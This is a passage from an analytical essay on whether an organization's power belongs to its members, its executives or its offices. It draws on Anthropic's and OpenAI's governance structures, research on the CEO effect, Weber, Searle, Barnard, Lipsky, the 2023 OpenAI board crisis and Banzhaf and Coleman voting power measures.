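A stronger objection to Jensen and Meckling is that the drivers' contracts, the loan and the lease on the depot all name the company as a party, and they stay in force even if every shareholder sells on the same afternoon. It is hard to replace the company in these contracts with a list of its shareholders, who never agreed to pay the drivers and don't owe the bank anything. Jensen and Meckling can answer that being a party to contracts is what they meant by a legal fiction. That seems fair, but a fiction that leases a depot and owes money has practical effects, and whether it can also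 hold power depends on whether it is an agent.

### AI developers and their special shares

Some AI developers separate ownership from control by design. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two shares with no claim on any of that money largely settle who sits on its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

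| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

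The trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The holder of the Class F share decides the election of the other three. So outside investors could not decide the election of any director, even if they all voted the same way.

The co-founders are also large shareholders, but their shares do not account for their power. Each has about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven would have about 22% of the votes if only the Class A stock voted, but the special Class F share raises that to about 61%. A majority of the seven directs how that share votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can decide its vote. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than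 $100 billion, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that both hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote.

The listing also came close to testing whether rules affect power, since the voting rules changed while the co-founders stayed. Before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the trust had four seats, one of them vacant. The charter change increased the co-founders' power because the new share let them decide all three seats outside the trust's control, including the one that preferred investors had filled.

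The trust's power has limits too. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and acts only through the directors it elects and removes. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run the company only once enough co-founders have left.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. This duty mostly widens the directors' discretion rather than transferring power to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce it. If the freight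 company took this form, its directors would have to consider the baker's interests, but she could neither vote nor sue to enforce that duty.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation holds the decisive share. Bracy, a critic of the arrangement, describes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) a Class N share that lets the foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its 26% stake. (At Anthropic, Class N is the class without ordinary votes.) The foundation has no shareholders, so its own board answers to no owner. By June 2026, OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

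Control by a single founder is more familiar. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX, which now also develops AI models, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it listed in 2026. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. The activists owned part of Meta and may well have been right about its interests, but they could not change its policy by voting.

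### Scattered owners and outvoted owners

The freight company's shareholders lack control for a different reason from Anthropic's public investors. If 50,001 of the freight company's equal shareholders agreed on new directors, they could elect them and save the next depot. It seems more accurate to say that they could acquire this power by organizing than that they already have it. Three directors can save a depot by talking to each other, but 50,001 strangers would first have to find one another, and none of them has a good reason to pay for the search. Since power is a capacity that may go unused, someone could argue that the shareholders already hold it without using it. That view has some merit, and the Rockefeller case supports it.

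Anthropic's public investors could not win even if they organized. Means described the same position in the Pennroad Corporation of 1929, whose investors had no power "even as a group to control their own enterprise". Such firms are the clearest evidence that a company's power is not always its owners' power, although Ford's company and the many family firms in La Porta's sample are evidence that the two are sometimes the same.

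But shareholders are only some of a company's members. Even if they don't hold its power, a reductive account can assign that power to other people, such as trustees, co-founders or directors. Means's largest category, 44% of his firms, suggests the executives, who were in effect choosing the boards that were supposed to supervise them.

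## Whether executives hold the organization's power

If executives choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them, the company's power seems to belong to the executives. If the freight company's chief executive picked all five directors, writes the reports they read, and has never lost a vote, then needing the board's approval does little to limit what the chief executive can do.

### Michels on leaders and members

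In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that leaders come to dominate every large organization, even one that exists to fight domination. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which he had belonged to from 1902 to 1907.

He begins by arguing that ten thousand members cannot meet whenever something needs settling, so they choose delegates. Early labour organizations tried to control their delegates closely. Some English unions chose them by lot or in rotation. Italian farm workers let a representative negotiate over wages only with written authority signed by every member.

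Such arrangements fell out of use as the work became harder. Delegates needed to understand law and finance, and members with jobs of their own had no time to learn them. The German socialists opened a school for party officials in Berlin in 1906. Members then had to rely on summary reports from people who knew far more than they did, so in Michels's view their control over the leaders became a fiction.

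The leaders also became hard to replace, and they could exploit this by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with ordinary members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy."

Robert Michels called it a law that leaders come to control the organizations they run, but it is probably only a tendency. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes him but accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties. Lipset, Trow and Coleman's *Union Democracy* (1956) describes a well-known exception, the American printers' union, where two organized parties competed for office and incumbents regularly lost.

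Even where Michels is right, his evidence is mostly about leaders' power over members, which differs from a union's power over employers. Michels wrote that an isolated worker is defenceless against richer people, and that workers can resist only by combining. A union leader who ignores his members' views on tactics still cannot stop a factory unless they walk out. So he seems to decide how to use a power he could not have without them. An individualist can accept this and say that the leader holds the power with the members' help, which Abizadeh's definition allows.

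### Mills and the command posts

Michels's leaders each ran one organization, but the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of the largest American corporations, the federal government and the military formed a single elite. A few hundred giant companies had replaced an economy of small producers, and decisions in each of the three domains now affected the other two. In a slump, for example, the government could no longer risk letting key companies fail. These leaders therefore had to take one another into account, and they often moved between the top positions.

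Mills thought leaders' failure to act often mattered more than their decisions, so he didn't infer power from decisions alone. This fits the idea of power as a capacity.

Mills wrote that "power is not of a man". He argued that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without their positions. He called corporations, armies and governments the means of power, and said that nobody could be truly powerful without access to the command of one. His elite holds the power of these organizations only in the sense that its members are in a position to direct them. This account still reduces an organization's power to the power of individuals, since a person can hold a power that depends on having a certain job. But a list of the elite's personal qualities would not explain what they can do.

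### Galbraith's specialists

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The New Industrial State*, first published in 1967, thought that people placed a company's power too high in its hierarchy. Making a car takes knowledge of many fields, including metallurgy, chemistry, engineering, procurement and labour relations. A genius might master all of them, but geniuses are scarce and unpredictable, so companies train ordinary people "narrowly and deeply" and combine what they know. Galbraith also gave the example of the flights to the moon, which no individual genius arranged.

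John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "technostructure" for everyone who contributes specialized knowledge to a group decision. He called the technostructure, "not the management", the brain of the enterprise, in a passage quoted in *The Technostructure vs. Morgan's Metaphors*. An executive can reject a group's recommendation but lacks the information to replace it with a better one, so in Galbraith's view she cannot overrule the specialists on the details.

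Suppose the freight company has 40 depots that share warehouses and trucks, and an analyst has to decide how to divide the shared costs. If he divides them by number of parcels, one depot loses $2 million a year. If he divides them by weight, the same depot earns $1 million. He uses parcels, and the chief executive, who sees only the resulting loss, proposes closing the depot. She made the proposal, but the analyst's choice of method determined which depot she chose.

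The example partly supports Galbraith. The analyst affected the outcome, perhaps without knowing it, but the chief executive could have kept the depot open for any reason she liked, including sympathy for the town. She could also have hired another analyst. Her ignorance made it hard to decide well, but the decision was still hers. Galbraith's argument is more convincing for outcomes that nobody can produce by giving an order. The chief executive can have the depot's gates locked by sending a letter, but she could not design next year's timetable for 40 depots that way.

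Specialists may also need executives to protect them. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization*, which drew on surveys and interviews at a large technology company, argued that where specialties have become bureaucratic, a manager with formal authority over a specialist workforce defends their interests. The evidence comes from only one company, but it suggests a less sharp line between the technostructure and the management than Galbraith drew.

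### How researchers divide up performance

Michels, Mills and Galbraith relied mostly on examples. Since 1972, researchers have tried to measure how much leaders matter by comparing companies' results under different chief executives. In the invented table below, each number is a company's profit as a percentage of its assets. Every company changes its chief executive after the second year.

| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average under first chief executive | Average under second |
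|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Rival freight company | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Perfume maker | 15 | 13 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| Rival perfume maker | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The overall average is 10. Researchers measure the variation by squaring each number's distance from this average and taking the mean of the squares, which is 25 here. They then divide it up step by step:

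1. The yearly averages are 11, 9, 11 and 9, so each year is 1 point from the overall average. The square of 1 is 1, or 4% of the variation.
2. Freight companies average 8 and perfume makers 12, so each industry is 2 points from the overall average. This accounts for 4, or 16%.
3. Each company is 4 points above or below its industry's average. This accounts for 16, or 64%.
4. Each chief executive is 2 points above or below the company's average. This accounts for the remaining 4, or 16%, and is the "CEO effect".

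*Has the “CEO effect” increased in recent decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) cites a typical American sample in which the year accounted for 4% of the variation, the industry for 12%, the company for 19% and the chief executive for 13%. The other 52% was unexplained.

The order of the steps greatly affects the result. In the invented table, chief executives account for 96% of the variation if they are entered first, because knowing the chief executive also means knowing the company and the industry. In real data, *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports 52.8% with chief executives first and 18.0% with them last. Most researchers enter them last, which attributes to the company any variation it shares with the chief executive.

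The company's share covers whatever stays the same from one chief executive to the next. That includes the depots and the brand, but also people, such as a founding family or a loyal workforce. The share therefore doesn't measure what the company does apart from its people, so a large company effect is no evidence for a non-reductive account.

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of 13 industries over 20 years. They found that leaders mattered more in some industries than others, and more where companies advertised heavily than where they sold commodities. Few firms then used the title chief executive, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted any new president or chairman as a change of leader. Quigley and Hambrick think this almost certainly introduced considerable error.

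Many researchers took the study as the main evidence that circumstances leave leaders little influence. Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors had consistently shown that individual leaders do make a difference. Part of this disagreement is about how large an effect must be to count as important.

Later estimates vary widely. According to *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026), Alison Mackey attributed 29% of the variation in American companies' earnings to chief executives, 8% to the company and 6% to the industry. Quigley and Hambrick studied the chief executives of 1,015 American firms and found that their effect had grown, from 7.8% of the variation in profit relative to assets in 1950–1969 to 15.7% in 1990–2009. They suggest this happened because executives came under pressure to take bigger risks, faced faster-changing markets, and had more strategies to choose from.

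### How much is luck

In 2014 Markus Fitza objected that these methods attribute the effects of luck to chief executives. If several people each roll a die three times, their averages will differ, even though none is better at rolling dice. Chief executives' average results will also differ by chance, especially when their tenures are short.

Fitza tested this by keeping the real list of companies, years and chief executives but replacing the profits with random numbers. The CEO effect should then have been zero, but it averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

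Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with a standard correction for the number of variables in the model. The CEO effect was then 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. They also used a method that accounts for how years are grouped by CEO, CEOs by firm, and firms by industry. It gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data. This seems a good answer to the objection about random numbers.

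A method that compares chief executives' tenures counts lasting luck as part of each executive's effect on the company. When Mary Barra took over General Motors, for example, she inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches that resulted from decisions made years earlier. Quigley and Graffin accept that the method has this problem, but they expect lucky and unlucky events to cancel out over many chief executives.

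That reply looks mistaken. The CEO effect measures how far results spread, so good and bad luck don't cancel out as they would in an average. Suppose half of all chief executives add 2 points to profits and half subtract 2, so the average square is 4. If luck also adds or subtracts 1 point for a whole tenure, with even chances and regardless of ability, the totals are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the average square rises to 5. Luck therefore inflates the estimate overall, even though it hides some good leaders and makes some mediocre ones look good. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses.

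Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that allows for luck that persists from year to year. They keep the length of each leader's tenure but shuffle the order in which a company's leaders served, and check whether the real order fits the results better than the shuffled ones. Suppose a firm earns 8, 8 and 2 in three years, with Ann in charge for the first two and Bob for the third. In the real order, who was in charge explains all of the variation in earnings. In the shuffled order, with Bob first and Ann in the other two years, it explains only a quarter. One firm isn't enough to rule out luck because there are only two possible orders, but if the real order consistently fit better across many firms, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

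Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but clear effects for sports coaches. Quigley et al. (2021), however, described the evidence for a meaningfully large CEO effect as growing. Firms whose two leaders served equally long add no information to Berry and Fowler's test, which also requires an assumption about how soon a leader's decisions affect results.

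### Managers who move and leaders who die

Another way to separate a manager's influence from a company's is to follow managers who change companies. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar did this in *Managing with Style* (2003) and found that the same manager tended to make similar choices about investment, borrowing and cost-cutting at different companies. This is more direct evidence about power than profits are, because managers decide these things.

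But companies don't choose managers at random. If the freight company hires someone who closed depots at her last firm, the board may have wanted closures before it met her. Quigley and Hambrick report that only about 5–7% of the chief executives in Mackey's sample had led more than one firm. Mackey concluded that these few probably weren't representative, because they had been unusually successful at their first firm and their new employers wanted leaders who would make a difference.

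Deaths avoid some of this difficulty, since no board or electorate chooses their timing. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died unexpectedly in office. According to Berry and Fowler, the study compared economic growth in a leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two. Growth changed by more than chance would predict in autocracies but not in democracies.

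In their own test, Berry and Fowler also found that national leaders affect their countries' economies, more so in autocracies. They found that American state governors affect public finances and crime, but found no effect on overall prosperity. They found no evidence of similar effects for mayors. William Easterly and Steven Pennings dispute that leaders matter more in autocracies. They estimate that leaders account for at least as much of the variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies, and that growth just varies more in autocracies.

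### Officials who buy for the state

Officials far below presidents and governors also make decisions with large effects. Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi studied some of them in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), using 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2015. Because some officials bought for several organizations, and some organizations used several officials, the researchers could examine whether a high price for the same product was due to the official or the organization.

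Officials and organizations together accounted for about 60% of the variation in prices, and both contributed substantially. A hospital might overpay for gloves because its buyer runs auctions badly, because suppliers dislike dealing with that hospital whoever the buyer is, or both. But as with companies, the organization's measured effect may include the effects of people in it, such as a hospital director who pays suppliers late.

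This is a difficulty for the view that an organization's power reduces to that of its executives, because it means much of what a public body achieves can depend on junior staff. In companies, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers had important but smaller effects. Their study did not cover people as low in the hierarchy as Galbraith's specialists.

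### Performance and power

All these figures except Bertrand and Schoar's concern results, such as profits, growth and prices, and a person's effect on results can differ greatly from that person's power. Suppose the chief executive closes the depot, which ruins the town and raises the freight company's return on assets from 9.0% to 9.1%. Her decision would hardly show up in a study of performance, and her power to close the depot would not show up at all if she never used it.

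The effects also measure differences between leaders, so a small effect is compatible with a great deal of power. If a company only ever appoints people who would make the same sensible decisions, replacing one with another changes nothing. Diamond writes that if there were no CEO effect, one could do the job by tossing coins, but doing so might bankrupt such a company within a year. He suggests that most chief executives are about equally competent, since firms dismiss the bad ones and others copy the brilliant ones. *Forget the CEO chair and become a sports coach or a politician* (2025), a blog post about Berry and Fowler's results, also lists the selection of similar, highly capable candidates as a possible reason for finding no effect.

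An executive can also have a large effect while having little power. If investors panic because a chief executive has fallen ill, she affects the company's value without being able to determine it, so her effect is not power by Gilabert's definition.

Differences between industries are more informative. Diamond contrasts the heads of perfume companies, who can choose among many products and markets, with the heads of regulated utilities and railways, who may need permission to raise a price. Freedom to choose is part of what power means, so where regulators restrict it, executives have less power over prices, however talented they are.

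A more direct way to find out what the freight company's chief executive has power over is to ask what would happen if she tried. She can prevent the depot's closure alone, because if she refuses to propose it, the depot stays open whatever the directors want. If the directors always follow her, it is also roughly right to say that she holds the power to close the depot while she has the job. It is much less plausible that she holds the company's power to run a network of 40 depots, because that takes knowledge that no executive has.

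## Whether power belongs to the office or to the person in it

The chief executive of a freight company can close a depot only while she has her job. If she resigns on Friday, her successor can send the closure letters on Monday, and the depot manager will act on them even if the two have never met. This is a reason to think that the power belongs to the office and that she only had the use of it.

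Weber gave the classic description of organizations in which power passes smoothly from one officeholder to the next. Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that his wife Marianne published it after his death. The description is an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened model that Weber did not expect real organizations to match exactly.

### Weber's officials

Suppose a tax inspector has checked a freight company's accounts for thirty years. In Weber's model, rules determine which companies she can examine, what she can demand from them, and when she can force them to comply. She can fine the freight company for late records, but she can't order it to keep a depot open.

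Her post is part of a hierarchy, so the company can appeal to her supervisor. But Weber adds in *Bureaucracy* that a higher public office normally has no right to take over the business of a lower one. The supervisor's right to overturn one of her decisions doesn't entitle him to make all of them.

Officials in the model keep written files of their decisions, and even of their preliminary discussions, so a newcomer can find out what the company promised ten years ago.

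The official has a fixed salary, can expect a pension, and got her post by passing an examination. Weber thought appointment suited a bureaucracy better than election, because elected subordinates don't depend on their superiors' good opinion and can compete with them for votes.

An official does not own the building, the computers or the money she collects, and she must account for what she uses. She also cannot sell the post, as holders of some offices once could. Judges often have a right to stay in office, but Weber saw this as a way to keep them independent, not as a form of ownership.

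When a company pays a fine imposed by an inspector, it obeys the law and not the inspector personally. The law also binds the inspector when she gives orders. Weber contrasted this with traditional authority, under which people owe loyalty to a chief in person, and with charismatic authority, under which they follow a leader because they trust in his heroism or revelation. The company will also pay a fine imposed by the next inspector, whereas a prophet's followers might ignore anyone who took his place.

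Weber found the same pattern in companies, armies, parties and churches. He thought it so durable that officials would normally keep working after a revolution or under an enemy occupation, which amounts to a replacement test on a whole government. But he did not think the model fitted the people at the top, because ministers need no technical training and a capitalist entrepreneur has made his position his own, much as a monarch has.

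### How offices can exist if only individuals act

Weber thought that only individuals act, but he could still explain how an office outlasts everyone who holds it. People have ideas of states and offices, partly as things that exist and partly as things they ought to obey, and Weber thought these ideas had a powerful and often decisive influence on what individuals do. On this view, the office of inspector exists to the extent that people are likely to treat whoever fills it in a certain way. Their expectations survive an inspector's retirement because they apply to whoever holds the office. So an office can persist without being an agent, and a person still does everything that is done in its name.

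In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman saw a modern organization as a structure of positions whose occupants can change. In his view, a theory of such an organization has to explain how the positions came into being, what motivates people to fill them, and how this system of incentives sustains itself. He compared social life to the simulation games that some teachers use. Each role in such a game comes with a goal and a set of permitted moves, and the rules determine how each move affects the other players. The players bring only their ability to pursue a goal.

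If the freight company promotes a driver to depot manager and pays her a bonus for punctual deliveries, she may soon argue against the longer breaks she used to demand. Her new position has given her a different goal, even though her character hasn't changed.

Coleman called his method a special variant of methodological individualism. It requires an explanation to go only deep enough for whatever somebody wants to change, even if it stops short of individuals. For example, someone who wanted fewer late tax payments might need to know how the tax office rewards its inspectors, but not who they are.

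Coleman was also willing to call organizations actors. *Coleman on the elementary actor* (2012) quotes him as writing that a minimal corporate actor arises as soon as the principal, whose interests are at stake, and the agent, who acts, are different people. This definition is so broad that a man who sends his neighbour to buy milk would form a corporate actor with her, though few would credit the pair with a power of its own. Another post on the same blog, *Coleman’s house-of-cards theory of structures* (2015), reads him as sceptical about whether persistent social structures exist at all. The two readings are compatible if positions last only as long as enough people have reasons to fill them and to deal with those who do.

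### Searle on powers that depend on acceptance

The philosopher John Searle argued that the powers of such positions depend on other people recognizing them. A row of stones, unlike a high wall, can keep people out only if they accept it as a border. Searle said that the stones then have a status function, which he expressed in the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A woman who counts as a tax inspector in a certain country, for example, has rights and duties that her physical strength could not give her. Searle called these deontic powers. *Searle on social ontology* (2011) gives the example of a member of the American Philosophical Association, who has a right to attend its annual conference because other people recognize that status.

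Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, holds that such facts exist only because people collectively accept or recognize them, but that someone who denies them is still mistaken. A shopkeeper who believes that the inspector has no authority will still have to pay. Searle also argues that people both create and maintain institutions through declarations. Addressing an envelope to "the Inspector of Taxes" might be a small example of this maintenance.

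It is not obvious who must accept an inspector's powers for her to have them. The sociologist Kingsley Davis (1942) distinguished a status, which a whole society recognizes, from an office, which belongs to a deliberately created organization and has specific rules within a limited group. The inspector's powers probably depend less on the shopkeeper's acceptance than on that of judges, banks and her own colleagues.

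Lukes's objection also applies to an individualist who might conclude that Searle has reduced the office to attitudes, since the office would vanish if everyone stopped accepting it. Those attitudes are themselves about an office. Many people also have no attitude to the particular power. Suppose an old statute lets inspectors demand records from the past six years, and everyone in the tax office has forgotten it. The inspectors still have this power because people accept statutes in general, and someone could discover the statute tomorrow.

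The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats Searle's theory separately from individualist ones. Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, calls part of it anti-individualist because Searle thinks people can have intentions of the form "we intend" that don't break down into separate individual intentions. So Searle did not see his account as a reduction to individual attitudes. Miller also objects that the account makes human rights depend on acceptance, which is a serious problem for a theory of morality but a less serious one for a theory of official powers, such as a tax inspector's.

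Millions of people's acceptance helps give the inspector her power to examine the freight company, but almost none of those people can examine it themselves. The office can't hold the power either, because it is not an agent. So "the power belongs to the office" most naturally means that whoever holds the office has the power, which a reductive account can accept. If the post is empty for a month, nobody has the inspector's power, but somebody has the power to appoint a new inspector, and an individualist can ask who.

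### What a retiring inspector takes with her

The inspector now retires, and the tax office appoints a qualified successor. This is the replacement test applied to one post.

| What she could do | What it rested on | After she retires |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records and charge tax | The law | Her successor can do it at once |
| Notice that the company has entered truck leases in the wrong year | Skill | Her successor has to learn it, with help from the files |
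| Get missing papers in a day by phoning the finance director | A personal contact | Her successor has to send a formal notice and wait a month |
| Persuade the company to settle a dispute | The law and her reputation | Her successor can do it less often |

Dahl's measure can show how the office and the person combine in the last row. Suppose the company disputes a $200,000 bill. The probability that it pays without going to court is 0.2 if no inspector presses the claim, 0.9 if the old inspector does, and 0.6 if her successor does. The old inspector's power over the payment was 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and her successor's is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

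There is no correct way to divide the 0.7 between her and the office, such as 0.4 to the office and 0.3 to her, because the extra 0.3 existed only while she held the office. If she phones the finance director a week after retiring, the probability will stay at 0.2, so her power without the office is zero.

Even the previous inspector's skill came partly from the post. Weber noted that officials add to their technical training a special knowledge of facts gained through their work, and that this increases their power. He thought a trained permanent official was more likely to get his way in the long run than the minister above him. The new inspector will gain similar knowledge if she stays long enough, so a test on her first morning exaggerates how much power left with her predecessor.

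### Orders that people refuse

Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He thought people accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organization's purpose and their own interests, and are able to carry it out. *Chester Barnard's moral persuasion, authenticity, and trust* calls this his "acceptance view of authority".

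Executives can usually give orders without worrying about whether employees will obey, because employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without question. A driver who receives a new route will normally just drive it. But if the chief executive tells him to drive for twenty hours without sleep, he may refuse despite her position.

Barnard's point is evidence against the idea that rules alone create power, but less so against Weber's view, because Weber had defined authority as a probability of obedience. It also doesn't show that power is personal, since people obey whoever has the post when orders fall within the zone of indifference. Barnard distinguished this authority of position from an authority of leadership, which comes from a person's ability, and he thought that someone with both could get people to accept orders far outside the zone. The old inspector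 was in much the same situation. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, also notes how much weight Barnard gave to informal relations, which an organization chart leaves out.

### Officials who make policy

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, make public policy in important ways through their daily encounters, and that it is not made only by legislators or senior administrators. A police officer cannot arrest everyone who breaks a law in front of him, so he has to choose whom to arrest. Prison guards could report inmates for "silent insolence", and it was up to the guard to decide what counted as a dirty look.

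More rules do not necessarily remove this discretion. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that workers could enforce only the most basic ones consistently. Some situations are too complicated for detailed instructions, and people want officials to respond to individual circumstances. The tax inspector might be responsible for 300 companies and have time to inspect 40. If she picks those whose accounts arrive late, lateness becomes a reason for an inspection, although no minister decided that it should.

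Discretion also gives officials power over other organizations. In Boston, judges could send defendants to counselling and job training programmes instead of prison. The judges sent more people than the programmes could take, and sometimes the wrong people. The programmes' administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on the judges for referrals.

This is strong evidence that officials do more than apply rules, but weaker evidence that their power is personal, because Lipsky traced their discretion to the structure of the work. A new teacher with forty pupils will face the same choices as the last one and may well develop similar shortcuts. So an office can give its holder powers that nobody wrote into its rules. The Russian purchasing data suggest that individual officials matter as well.

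Lipsky thought front-line officials had limited freedom, since political and administrative leaders still set benefit levels and decide which categories of people can receive them. The Russell Sage Foundation's page for the anniversary edition of *Street-Level Bureaucracy* adds that agencies can bring this work into line with public purposes and regularly do. Lipsky may have paid too little attention to senior managers. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* argues from a qualitative study that they too have considerable discretion, and that their use of it contributes to the confusion and shortages their staff have to cope with.

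### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, which governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, chose its own members, so investors and employees had no vote. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details.

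OpenAI's directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon supported Altman's return, and on Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it.

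Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members.

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, because it did so and nobody could overrule it. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. However, the board lacked the power to keep OpenAI running under somebody else. That required the staff's help, which almost all of them refused to give. Barnard would have said that the new arrangement fell outside their zone of indifference.

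An individualist can point out that the rules stayed the same all week. Murati and Shear each held the office of chief executive, with its formal powers, but neither could win the workforce's loyalty. Altman held no office at OpenAI for most of that time and still got his way. If power belonged to offices, this should not have happened. It looks more like Weber's charismatic authority, or simply like many individuals deciding whom they would work for.

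But Altman wanted the office back, which suggests that it added to his power. From outside, he could not sign OpenAI's contracts or direct its research. His supporters could not vote the directors out and had to persuade them to leave, so the directors could still bargain. Altman accepted an investigation and returned without his seat on the board, which he regained only in March 2024. The employees' threat was credible largely because Satya Nadella, as Microsoft's chief executive, could offer them all jobs and enough computers to work on.

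It's also uncertain how much of the staff's support was for Altman personally. Many employees expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Some may have objected mainly to the board's refusal to explain itself. A different chief executive who promised to save the sale and could explain the dismissal might have kept more of the staff.

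Weber's model helps explain why the board's formal power was so fragile. His officials do not own the means of doing their work, so a clerk who walks out leaves the files and the building behind. OpenAI's researchers did not own its computers either, but much of what the company needed was their knowledge, and Microsoft could supply the rest. The freight company's drivers are in a weaker position. If its board dismissed a popular chief executive, most drivers would probably keep working, because no rival has offered them all jobs and trucks.

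No office gave OpenAI's employees the power to reverse the board's decision, and hardly any of them could have done it alone. If one engineer had threatened to leave, the directors could have accepted her resignation and hired a replacement.

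## Whether members' powers add up to the organization's power

More than 700 OpenAI employees together did what hardly any of them could have done alone. An individualist might say that each had a little power and that these powers added up. This claim is easiest to check where people vote, because a voting rule determines exactly which groups can get the outcome they want.

### Counting coalitions

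A coalition here is any set of members who vote yes, from nobody to everyone. A voting rule is a list of the coalitions that can pass a decision. The freight company's five directors can form 32 coalitions, and 16 of them win under majority rule: ten with three directors, five with four, and one with all five.

A member's Banzhaf measure is the fraction of the other members' possible vote combinations in which that member's vote decides the result. It is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, though Lionel Penrose had published the same idea in 1946. Brandt's four colleagues can vote in 16 combinations. Brandt's vote decides the result when exactly two of them vote yes, which happens in six combinations, so Brandt's Banzhaf measure is 6/16, or about 0.38.

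Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, defends three other measures, which James Coleman proposed in 1971:

- **The body's power to act (A)** is the number of winning coalitions divided by the number of all coalitions.
- **A member's power to prevent action (P)** is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left.
- **A member's power to initiate action (I)** is the share of losing coalitions that would win if that member joined.

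The table applies these measures to the same five directors under four different rules.

| Yes votes needed | Winning coalitions | Board's power to act | Each director's Banzhaf value | Each director's power to prevent | Each director's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Three | 16 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Four | 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
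| Five | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.03 |

If the company switches from majority rule to unanimity, the board's power to act falls from 16/32 to 1/32, even though its members are the same. Each director can then block any closure but can rarely bring one about.

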